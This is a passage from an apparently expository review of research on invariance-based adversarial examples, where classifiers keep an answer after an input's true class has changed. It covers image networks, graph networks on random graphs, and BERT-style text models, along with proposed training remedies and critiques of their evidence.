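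In one example, the source was a goose and the target a Scottish terrier. The final picture looks like the dog, but the network still classifies it as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of five photographs on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and both networks behaved this way. With the adversarially trained network, faint traces of the source sometimes remained. Confidence also stayed high along the whole straight line from source to final picture, and fell quickly just beyond it.

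This can be reconciled with the findings of Engstrom and colleagues because the traversal is a much easier task. It only has to hold the confidence in a single class fixed, while feature matching has to reproduce all the features. The features can change a great deal between goose and dog while that confidence stays the same.

If the network classifies the original terrier correctly, the final picture is also a failure of sensitivity, because it is a near-copy of the terrier. The straight line is better evidence of invariance, because the network's answer stays the same along it while people stop seeing a goose and later start seeing a dog, perhaps with some unreadable blends in between.

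Tausani and colleagues search for invariant images without gradients. Their method, "stretch and squeeze", uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary a code of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture. The algorithm favours pictures that are as far as possible from a reference image but have nearly the same score for one class, such as "cup". It can measure the distance in pixels or in the features of a chosen layer.

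For a ResNet-50 trained at an l_2 budget of 3, the pictures ended up an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference, about twice the distance between two typical photographs. The class score fell by about a third, so the invariance is only approximate. Pushing the pixels apart mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing apart the features of a middle layer changed texture and colour, and pushing apart those of a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

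Twenty-five people then sorted such pictures into 12 categories. They recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the ordinary network's at every depth, but the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise as the search moved to deeper layers, while the ordinary network's became easier. These data support the claim that the advantage of l_2 training shrinks with depth, which is weaker than Tausani and colleagues' conclusion that it fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable. Pictures from a network trained under l_infinity didn't become harder to recognise with depth, though that test used other robust networks instead of people to recognise them.

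The generator was trained on natural images, so this search is unlikely to find the noise-like pictures that Feather and colleagues found. The search can therefore make a network's invariances look more sensible than they are.

### Less sensitivity, but in better directions

These results are consistent with each other if adversarial training changes both how strongly the features respond to image changes overall and which changes they respond to most. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) separates the two by squaring the features' response to small image changes and averaging it over many images. The total across all directions of change measures overall sensitivity, and each direction's share of the total shows how that sensitivity is distributed.

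Suppose an image can change in only two ways, one that people find meaningful and one that looks like noise, and that the two move the features in unrelated directions. The numbers below are invented:

| Network | Features move, meaningful change of size 1 | Features move, noise of size 1 | Meaningful share of squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 10 | 4% |
| Robust | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |

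A feature-matching search that has to move the features by 3 finds the smallest input change that does so. In the ordinary network, that change is noise of size 0.3, which people would barely notice, while in the robust network it is a meaningful change of size 3. So the robust network looks much more human in this test, as Engstrom and colleagues found.

Now suppose that a meaningful change has size 1, and that either network changes its answer once its features have moved by 1.5. The ordinary network's features move by 2, so its answer changes. The robust network's features move by only 1, so it keeps its old answer, as the robust MNIST models did. Unbounded searches mainly reveal how a network's sensitivity is divided among directions, while a bounded attack depends on how far the features move in response to a meaningful change. Adversarial training can increase the share of sensitivity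 in meaningful directions while reducing the absolute response to a meaningful change.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found evidence for both parts of this account in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They fitted linear models that predict people's brain-scan responses from a network's features, then searched for the image changes, of l_2 size up to about 5, that would alter the predictions most. Predictions based on robust networks shifted much less than those based on ordinary ones. The changes designed for robust networks also carried over to other networks and looked meaningful, consistent with the finding that robust networks can guide image changes that make people report a different animal. But the change that shifts predictions most usually differs between networks, so these measurements don't show whether a robust network responds less to the same meaningful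 change.

### Are the two findings independent?

Tramèr and colleagues reply to Engstrom and colleagues that the findings are "orthogonal". They study the final answer under bounded changes, and they argue that robustness at too large a budget forces the answer to stay constant but implies nothing about the features. (They describe the earlier test as using the class scores, when it used the layer before. Their argument doesn't depend on this.)

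They are right as a matter of logic, and the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues is an extreme case. Its full set of internal features is different for every image, so it loses no information about the image, yet it can produce the same output for a goose and a dog. A robustness certificate likewise constrains only the network's output.

Invariant features do imply an invariant answer, because a network must give the same answer to two inputs with identical features. This can cause an invariance failure in Binary-ABS, which converts each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. That step can make an altered digit identical to the original, so the model cannot detect the change. Binary-ABS was not adversarially trained, but an adversarially trained network could learn a similar cut-off in its early layers.

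So "orthogonal" is too strong a description of what happens in practice. Adversarial training adjusts all the layers together, and if the internal features responded less to meaningful changes in the input, the final answer would also change less. We can't tell from the two experiments whether this happens, because they used different networks. Engstrom and colleagues trained on photographs at a budget that probably changes few human labels, while the clearest MNIST failures involve budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, at which many labels do change. A network trained at such an excessive budget might have much more invariant features than the photograph networks.

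The relabelled digits that Tramèr and colleagues published could be used to test this directly. One could pass an original 3 and its altered version, which people read as a 5, through the same robust network and compare how far the features move with the usual distance between real 3s and real 5s. If the features move most of that distance and the network still outputs 3, the error comes from the final step, which turns features into an answer. If they hardly move, the internal layers are already too invariant to the change.

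## Does the same problem arise with graphs and text?

For images, people have to supply the correct label, and the budget limits the l_p norm of the change in pixel values. For artificial graphs, researchers can calculate the correct label. For text, an attacker replaces words, and the rule for allowed replacements need not use an l_p norm.

### Graphs whose labels can be calculated

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic from the paper's features, such as its words, and from its neighbours. An attacker adds or removes edges at one node, usually within a limit on the number of edges changed, which is an l_0 bound. People can't easily tell by inspecting a large graph whether a node's correct class has changed, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness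 in Graph Machine Learning*, generated random graphs from rules they chose.

Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each assigned to one of two classes with equal probability. Each node has 21 features drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the node's class. An edge joins two nodes with probability p = 0.63% if they belong to the same class and q = 0.15% if they don't. A typical node has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora, a standard citation network.

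Another setting, K, is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations. At K = 0.5, a classifier that uses only the features is right at most 59% of the time, so the edges matter a great deal. At K = 5, it can be right 99% of the time.

Gosch and colleagues then add a new node and ask for its class. Because they know the rules, they can calculate how probable each class is, given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no classifier can be more accurate on average. They use it in place of the human oracle, so an edit counts as changing a node's true class if it changes the Bayes classifier's answer.

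### One node, edge by edge

Suppose a new node has three neighbours of class A and one of class B. From the proof that Gosch and colleagues give, one can work out how strongly each edge counts. An edge to an A node raises the log-odds of class A (the logarithm of how many times more probable A is than B) by

$$\log\frac{p}{q}+\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\log 4.2+0.005\approx 1.44,$$

and an edge to a B node lowers them by the same amount. If the graph contains equally many nodes of each class and the new node's features lie exactly at the centre for class A, the features add K²/2. At K = 1 the log-odds start at 0.5 + (3 − 1) × 1.44 = 3.38. The attacker now connects the node to more B nodes:

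| Edges added | A neighbours | B neighbours | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.94 | 28% |

The third edge changes the true class. Removing an edge to an A node has the same effect as adding one to a B node, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no other edits change the class faster. At K = 5 the features contribute 12.5 instead of 0.5, so the attacker needs 11 new edges to change the class.

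For many nodes, a few edges are enough. The table shows how often the true class changed when the researchers connected each test node to nodes of the other class:

| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it had | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

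The last row follows from counting neighbours. If a node starts with d neighbours and an attacker adds d + 2 B neighbours, B neighbours outnumber A neighbours by at least two, and only unusually clear features can outweigh that.

Some earlier attacks had to preserve the distribution of the number of edges per node, to keep the change unnoticeable. A node's true class can still change under this constraint. For example, an attacker can take one edge between two A nodes and one between two B nodes and swap their ends, so that both edges join different classes while every node keeps its number of neighbours. In a second kind of random graph, enforcing the constraint made almost no difference to how far networks kept the same prediction past the point where the true class changed.

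### Measuring over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call the graph version of an invariance-based adversarial example an over-robust example. In such an example, the network classifies the original node correctly but keeps the same prediction after the node's true class has changed.

To measure how common the failure is, they count the edge changes that a network withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of neighbours and average over the nodes. They do this twice. R(f) counts all the changes, as an ordinary robustness test does, and R(f, g) counts only those made before the true class changes. Over-robustness is the share of the ordinary score that lies beyond that point:

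$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

If a network's prediction for the node above stays the same as four edges are added, the ordinary score counts all four changes, but only the first two preserve the node's true class. For that node alone, over-robustness is 1 − 2/4 = 50%.

They tested six types of graph network with a budget equal to the node's number of neighbours. One attack connects the node to the B nodes whose features most resemble its own, so a network has little reason to notice anything wrong. The other, Nettack, chooses edges that are likely to fool a graph network. These are some of the results at K = 0.5:

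| Model | Test accuracy | Over-robustness, look-alike attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (a standard graph network) | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
| GraphSAGE (another graph network) | 70.6% | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |

All six graph networks scored between 29% and 33% under the look-alike attack, close to the score of the network that ignores edges. Because no edge attack can change that network's predictions, it is as over-robust as a model can be in this test.

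Nettack gives lower over-robustness figures because it often changes a network's answer before the true class changes. At K = 2, GCN's over-robustness was 14.1% under the look-alike attack and only 0.8% under Nettack. So the same network can be too sensitive to some edges and too insensitive to others, like the robust MNIST network that PGD fooled at a budget of 0.4. Over-robustness depends on the attack as well as the network, so a low score under Nettack doesn't mean that the network follows the true class. Ranking the networks by ordinary robustness or by the version that respects the true class gave consistent results when the attack was strong enough, but the rankings could differ considerably with weak attacks.

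### Why label propagation helps

Label propagation repeatedly updates each node's class scores by mixing its neighbours' scores with its own starting values. Labelled nodes start from their known class, and in the combined method the other nodes start from the graph network's predictions. Adding this step to GCN lowered over-robustness under both attacks and raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points at K = 0.5.

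The improvement suggests that the graph networks lack information they need to detect the change. The Bayes classifier uses the labels of the new node's neighbours, but the networks classify the node from features and edges alone. At K = 0.5, features reveal little about a neighbour's class, and the look-alike attack picks neighbours whose features are misleading. Gosch and colleagues call the failure to use known labels a significant limitation of graph networks.

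The experiment shows that true classes change within common perturbation budgets and that ordinary graph networks often don't change their predictions to match. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the experiment can't show that robust training makes the problem worse. Gosch and colleagues leave open what kind of robustness the defences for graph networks improve.

The exact ground truth also depends on how we interpret an added edge. In the random graphs, a node gets its class before its edges, and the Bayes classifier treats an attacker's edges as if the original rules had produced them. That is reasonable if someone takes over an honest user's account and starts behaving differently, the case Gosch and colleagues have in mind. But if an outsider attaches false links to an account that hasn't changed, the original class is still right, and a network that keeps predicting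 it is correct.

In real graphs, nobody knows the rules that determine a node's class. On Cora-ML, another citation network, Gosch and colleagues connected papers to papers on a single different topic. For papers with only one neighbour, GCN's median prediction stayed the same after more than ten new edges. In the random graphs, where edges matter, a node's class changes on average after at most as many edits as it has neighbours. They therefore conjecture that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. Label propagation reduced this extreme robustness at similar accuracy. The conjecture remains untested because the true classes of the altered papers are unknown.

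### Fickle and obstinate examples in text

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested the effect of robust training. They call sensitivity-based examples "fickle" because the model changes its answer too easily, and invariance-based ones "obstinate" because the model keeps an answer it should change.

They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks that compare two pieces of text. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. Both questions in one pair asked for the difference between analogue and digital systems. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, the pair should no longer have counted as duplicates, but BERT still classified it that way, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

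For fickle examples, the attacker may replace any number of words with near-synonyms. For obstinate ones, the attacker replaces a single word with its antonym, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. The main defence, SAFER, swaps random words for near-synonyms throughout training and keeps the original label. A second defence, A2T, is ordinary adversarial training for text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with synonym attacks first and antonym attacks second:

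| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% / 57.5% | 30.9% / 55.9% | 21.2% / 44.9% | 18.9% / 40.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% / 56.5% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 13.0% / 42.4% |
| SAFER | 10.6% / 63.3% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 4.9% / 46.1% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% / 34.3% | 27.5% / 33.0% | 15.7% / 16.2% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

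SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful, but it made antonym attacks more successful in all four cases, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe both SAFER and A2T as more vulnerable to obstinate examples, but the results for A2T don't support this. Its antonym errors rose by one or two points in two cases and fell in the other two, once by almost nine points.

This matters because A2T is closer to PGD training than SAFER, which uses random swaps instead of searching for ones that fool the model. But A2T reduced synonym errors less than SAFER did, so its effect may have been too weak for a drawback to appear.

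The size of SAFER's effect depends on the kind of edit. When the researchers added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. They also assumed that most antonym swaps change the correct label, and chose tasks and examples for which this was likely, but they don't report having people count how many swaps did. In their counterexample, changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather doesn't affect whether the speaker recommends going out. A model that keeps its answer there is correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

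The near-synonyms may contribute to the problem too. Chen and colleagues took them from GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, as antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" often do. Some of SAFER's swaps could therefore have reversed a sentence's meaning while keeping its label, much as PGD training can label a 5 as a 3.

### Training on both kinds of example

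Balanced adversarial training, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a contrastive loss to ordinary training. A contrastive loss moves the model's internal representations of some inputs closer together and those of others further apart. For each text x, the method makes a version with synonyms, x_f, and a version with antonyms, x_o. The triplet version of the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_f)+m-d(x,x_o)\big),$$

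where d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and m is the required gap. Suppose the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3. With m = 1, the value the researchers chose, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

Compared with ordinary training, the balanced method lowered both error rates in all four cases and changed accuracy on unaltered text by less than one percentage point. It was far less resistant to synonyms than SAFER, but did much better on antonyms.

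The improvement may also be specific to antonyms, since training and testing drew on the same substitution sets. On MNLI, which has three classes, an attack fails whenever the model changes its answer, even to the wrong class. The antonym score therefore measures how often the answer changes, without checking that the new answer is correct. QQP has only two classes, so a changed answer is correct whenever the swap changed the true label.

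### Questions that lose their meaning

Text models can be obstinate even without robust training. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) attacked a large BERT model that answers questions about a passage or reports that it contains no answer. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of the same answer rose to 99%.

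The attack replaces names in a question with others of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech, and keeps the most promising questions for further changes. It succeeds only if the model gives its original answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search budgets, word swaps succeeded on 95% of questions and name swaps on about 55%.

Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind. Only 51% of the word swaps produced a sensible question with a different answer or no answer, compared with 84% of the name swaps. Multiplying 55% by 84% suggests that name swaps exposed a real error on about 46% of questions.

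As a defence, they trained the model on altered questions labelled "no answer". Randomly altered questions cut the success rate of name swaps from 54.7% to 18.9%, and questions found by attacking the model cut it to 28.3%. The defences worked almost as well against names that the model hadn't seen in training. With random alterations, the overall F1 score, which measures how well the answers match the correct ones, stayed at 76.5, but it fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones.

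This adversarial training teaches the model to change its answer, so it doesn't test whether robustness to harmless edits causes obstinacy. But the researchers also took the model trained on random alterations and tested it on passages with an added distracting sentence, which should leave the answer unchanged. Its F1 score on these passages rose from 66.0 to 70.3. Becoming more responsive to the question made the model harder to distract, so the two kinds of robustness don't always conflict.

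### Does the trade-off depend on the norm?

The text results show that a model can become too invariant without an l_p budget. SAFER limits training to a list of replacements for each word, and its models still missed more antonyms. Counting the changed words wouldn't have separated harmless edits from harmful ones either. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of language models' internal representations, gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats. Replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" changes the meaning, while another one-word edit can be a paraphrase.

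Not every list of permitted edits creates the problem. Models trained with A2T, which also uses word replacements, showed no consistent rise in antonym errors. If SAFER's lists contained only true synonyms, its extra errors would involve changes it wasn't trained on, like those of MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1. If the lists contained antonyms, some of the training labels were wrong. Having people check the lists would help separate the two explanations.

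For graphs, Gosch and colleagues prove that a classifier can avoid both kinds of failure without losing accuracy. Both failures are disagreements with the Bayes classifier, so the Bayes classifier itself has neither. They count a changed answer as a failure only while the true class stays the same, so the permitted region ends where the class changes. No fixed number of edges marks that boundary for every node. In the worked example, the boundary is at three edges when K = 1 and eleven when K = 5, though the node has the same four neighbours in both cases.

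## Can a model be trained to resist both kinds of attack?

A classifier that always agreed with people would resist both kinds of attack. But where perturbations within the budget change many human labels, its robust accuracy would be low (at most about 12% on MNIST with a budget of 0.4), so high robust accuracy can't be the goal in those cases.

To get closer to such a classifier, researchers have changed the images used in adversarial training, the label given to an attacked image, or the region the attacker may search. Of the remedies for image models, they tested only those for MNIST on altered images that people had labelled. For the others, they report accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy, but neither measures whether a model changes its prediction when an image changes in a way people notice.

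### Rotating and shifting the digits

In Tramèr and colleagues' toy model, randomising every feature except x_1 during training would leave the network with only the feature that defines the class. To try this on MNIST, they needed to randomise properties they knew were irrelevant to a digit's class, and they chose position and angle. During training, their attacker rotates and shifts each digit slightly, then changes each pixel by up to ε.

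They trained networks this way at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the images at 0.4 that people had relabelled. These networks matched the human labels more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. But at large training budgets, they still matched the human labels less often than an undefended network did.

The rotations and shifts also made robustness harder to learn as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues expected this, because at a large budget some attacked digits no longer match their labels. Some of the better agreement may therefore come from the networks being less robust rather than from learning what defines a digit. The test also favoured the method, because the attack that made the test images relies on rotations and shifts too.

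A shifted 3 is still a 3, so this kind of augmentation never trains the network on small changes that alter the label. Training on such changes requires adding images that people have relabelled.

### Training on relabelled digits

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* describes an attempt to train a model to resist both kinds of attack. The researchers made 500 images with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them, taking the most common answer for each image as the human label. They started with two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with PGD training at an l_infinity budget of 0.3. They trained each further on the 500 images, once with the human labels and once with labels from the algorithm. In a last experiment, they trained the ordinary network on both kinds of attack at once, adding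 the 500 images with their human labels to every batch of 1,000 PGD images.

They then measured accuracy on unaltered digits, robust accuracy on 100 PGD images, and agreement with humans on 100 of the images that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Robust accuracy | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
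| Ordinary, then algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD, then algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training in sequence works badly. When the PGD-trained network was then trained on the human-labelled images, its agreement rose by 9 points but its robust accuracy fell by 37 points, presumably because nothing in the later training preserved what it had learnt from PGD. The ordinary network didn't improve even on the kind of image used in its later training.

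Training on both kinds at once gave the best compromise, though it didn't match the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy or the ordinary network's agreement. To compare the three, the researchers combine the two scores. If ψ is the share of attacks that are invariance-based, the combined score is ψ times the agreement plus (1 − ψ) times the robust accuracy:

$$\text{PGD: } 88.9-31.0\,\psi,\qquad \text{both: } 79.0-8.0\,\psi,\qquad \text{ordinary: } 80.0\,\psi.$$

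Joint training is best when between 43% and 90% of attacks are invariance-based. Its line crosses the line for PGD training where 9.9 = 23.0ψ, at ψ ≈ 0.430, and the line for ordinary training where 79.0 = 88.0ψ, at ψ ≈ 0.898.

The range is hard to apply because nobody knows what mixture of the two attacks a real model would face. An attacker who knew the model would choose whichever attack works better on it, so the lower of each network's two scores matters most. Joint training does best on that measure, with 71.0%, compared with 57.9% for PGD training and 0% for ordinary training.

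Joint training also seems to work better than splitting queries between the two networks. Answering 89% of queries with the PGD-trained network and the rest with the ordinary one would give roughly the same robust accuracy as joint training, 79%, but only about 60% agreement, which is 11 points lower. That difference is uncertain because each score is based on 100 images.

The combined score also assumes that people would still read every PGD image as the original digit. By a rough estimate from the hand-edited digits, a classifier that always agrees with people can have a true robust accuracy of at most about 74% at a budget of 0.3. Some of the ten-point drop in robust accuracy from joint training may therefore not be a real loss.

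Joint training was unstable, but after 923 rounds the network reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, enough to beat the other two networks for any ψ from about 0.10 to 0.96. The researchers suggest stopping early to keep such a result. But they probably picked round 923 because of its test scores. If so, the figures are too high, and a fair test would need new images.

### Which labels did the algorithm give?

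The worst results in the table come from the algorithm's labels, but it isn't clear what those labels were. The researchers define them as "the label of the starting input", which sounds like the class of the original digit. If so, this experiment directly tests what adversarial training does when it keeps the old label.

The scores don't fit that reading well. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, people relabelled between 21% and 55% of the algorithm's images, depending on the norm and budget. If the 500 new images were similar, the original label was still right for about half of them or more. Training on such labels should then not have reduced accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, which is below chance.

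The algorithm may instead have given each image the class of the digit it was moving towards. The network would then have learnt to label as 3s many images that still looked like ordinary 8s, which would make a collapse easier to understand. The researchers also write that the algorithm doesn't determine labels correctly, which makes more sense if it assigns new ones. If so, the experiment shows only that wrong labels do harm, not that keeping the old ones does.

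The researchers also don't explain how they got scores of 57.9% and 88.9% on 100 images, when each score should be a whole percentage. Their ordinary network's 99.9% on MNIST is unusually high compared with the 99.2% that Mądry and colleagues report for theirs. The differences between sequential and joint training are large, so the comparison is probably sound, but the experiment needs repeating to confirm the exact scores.

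The researchers note that Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 loss, which pushes the class scores to use all the information about the label, was not tested against PGD. They knew of no earlier method that protected against invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to perturbation-based ones.

### Softening the label of an attacked photograph

Raising the training budget alone works badly on photographs. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) raised it from 8/255 to 16/255 for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, a variant that compares the outputs for the original and attacked images, even accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1%. They attribute the drops to conflicting labels, as when an attacked image of a frog looks partly like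 a deer but training still labels it a frog.

Their ideal model would keep its answer on images that people label as before, follow the new label where it changes, and be free to answer anything when people see no class. They can't ask people during training, so their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, builds two kinds of attacked image and assumes that one kind keeps the human label and the other may change it. With a final budget of 16/255 and 110 passes through the data, it works as follows:

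1. For the first quarter of training, the budget is 4/255. It then grows steadily and reaches 12/255 after about 82 passes. Up to that point, training closely follows TRADES, so the network learns to give an attacked image the same output as the original.
2. From 12/255 to 16/255, training alternates between the two kinds of attacked image.
3. To make an image whose label may have changed, the method runs a PGD attack at a budget at least as large as the final one. In a robust network, such an attack tends to add features of another class. The method then shrinks the change to the current budget and trains the network on the result with a softened target.
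4. To make an image that should keep its label, the attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for perceptual distance from the original, measured with LPIPS. The target for this image is the network's output on the original.

The softened target mixes two of the network's own outputs:

$$\text{target}=\alpha\,f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where x is the original photograph and δ̂ the larger change from step 3. Suppose the network gives the original a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the strongly attacked version 20% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% for frog and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18% for deer. (These numbers are invented.) TRADES would have used 90% and 5%, so the new target lets the network be less sure that the picture shows a frog.

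The table compares the method with AWP, a strengthened form of TRADES, on CIFAR-10. The gradient-free attacks, Square and Ray-S, use only the network's outputs. Addepalli and colleagues believe that people would still give the images these attacks produce their original labels, even at a perturbation bound of 16/255.

| Network and training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
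|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18, Oracle-Aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Oracle-Aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

Robust accuracy improves at both budgets, and accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changes. None of these scores uses new human labels, so they can't show whether the network changes its prediction when an attack changes the label a person would give. The last column gives some reason to doubt that it does. AutoAttack includes gradient-based attacks, which Addepalli and colleagues expect to change some human labels at 16/255, yet their network keeps the original label more often than AWP's does.

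Removing both special treatments from the ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 80.2% to 77.2%. It raised accuracy under a gradient-based attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%, and under Square from 31.2% to 32.0%. So the treatments make the network change its answer more often under the gradient-based attack, as they should if that attack changes human labels. But they also slightly lower accuracy under Square, where the answer was supposed to stay the same.

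### Contrast, and what the method can't correct

Addepalli and colleagues suggest that an image's contrast largely determines how small a change can alter the label people give it. In their examples, changes large enough to make low-contrast photographs look like another class leave high-contrast ones recognisable. If each pixel can move by up to 16/255, or about 0.063, an attacker can darken an object and lighten its background until they match only if they initially differ by no more than about 0.125, so objects with higher contrast remain at least partly visible.

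Their network's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast photographs. This supports their claim that the extra robustness is mostly to harmless changes, but they judged by eye which changes were harmless.

The method also treats every change below 12/255 as label-preserving. The Livermore team found photographs whose apparent class had changed at 8/255, though only in about 2.8% of the test set. On these, the method would train the model to predict the old label throughout the early stages of training, as ordinary adversarial training does.

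A deeper difficulty is that the method relies on the network's own output to detect that a label has changed. Suppose a picture of a frog is altered so that people call it a deer, but the network is already insensitive to the difference. Its output is still "frog", and so is the softened target. The PGD attack is also unlikely to find that picture, because it searches for images that change the network's prediction. The method can therefore preserve a network's response to real changes, but it has no obvious way to restore a response that the network has lost.

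### A separate radius for each image

A single budget will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use two equally common points, one from each class and less than r apart, to show the harm a large budget can do. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of 0% at budget r, because each point has a differently labelled neighbour within r. A classifier that gives both the same label is wrong on half of the data, but its robust accuracy is 50%, the best possible. Optimising for robustness at that budget therefore favours the second classifier, even though it doesn't distinguish between the classes.

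A budget that is safe everywhere can be too weak where the classes are far apart. In another of their examples, two differently labelled points on the left of a plane are 0.2 apart, so the budget can't exceed 0.1. On the right, the two classes are 1.1 apart. A straight boundary that passes 0.1 from one of the right-hand points satisfies this budget, although there is room to stay 0.55 away from both.

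Chowdhury and Urner therefore define an adaptive robust loss. Take the most accurate possible classifier as a reference, and let B_ref(x) be the largest ball around x in which its answer stays the same. Let B_h(x) be the same for the model h. The loss counts example x with label y as an error if

$$h(x)\neq y\quad\text{or}\quad B_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\not\subseteq B_h(x).$$

In other words, the model must keep its prediction at least as far from each example as the reference classifier does. This sets a separate minimum radius for each example, but no maximum. Suppose the reference classifier changes its prediction at a distance of 0.4 from x, and the model doesn't change until 0.6. The model has missed a real change, yet x doesn't count as an error. The mistake shows up only if the data contain an example in the region the model gets wrong, and a sanitised dataset may not have one. Gosch and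 colleagues' measure for graphs does count robustness beyond the point where the true class changes.

### Estimating the radius from data

Nobody has the reference classifier for real images, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the training set. For each example, they measure the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label and set the radius to cρ, where c is a fixed fraction. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels can't overlap, because two differently labelled examples at distance D each have a ρ of at most D, so their radii add up to at most D/2 + D/2 = D.

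This rule gives far too large a radius on MNIST under l_infinity. Yang and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.990 from a training digit to the nearest digit with another label, so c = 1/2 gives an average radius of 0.495. Yet people gave a different label to 88% of the digits edited by hand within 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the average distance of 0.479 gives a radius of about 61/255, nearly eight times the usual budget. A smaller c would help, but we can't determine how small from the training set, because it doesn't contain the altered images that people would label differently.

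In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) also prove that their method need not reduce accuracy. The method replaces each training example with random points from the ball around it, then gives each new input the label of the nearest point. If every input has one correct label, the error rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. They base the conclusion in the paper's title partly on this result.

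The theorem concerns accuracy on inputs from the same source as the training data, not on altered images. The amount of data it requires also grows extremely fast with the number of input dimensions d. One factor in the formula is d^(d/2), which exceeds 10^1100 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The result holds in the limit of infinite data but gives no guarantee for a training set of 60,000 digits.

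The experiments used small networks on two-dimensional shapes and on six small tables of data, such as measurements of irises and banknotes. On one shape, made of wavy lines, an ordinary network misclassified 10.4% of points. Adding random points within a fixed radius of 2 raised the error to 20.8%, while adaptive radii lowered it to 3.8%. Here c was 2/3, so some balls could overlap. The adaptive networks also did well on an estimate of the adaptive robust loss, though on the heart-disease data they did slightly worse than ordinary networks. Chowdhury and Urner did not test photographs or digits, and did not have people relabel any examples.

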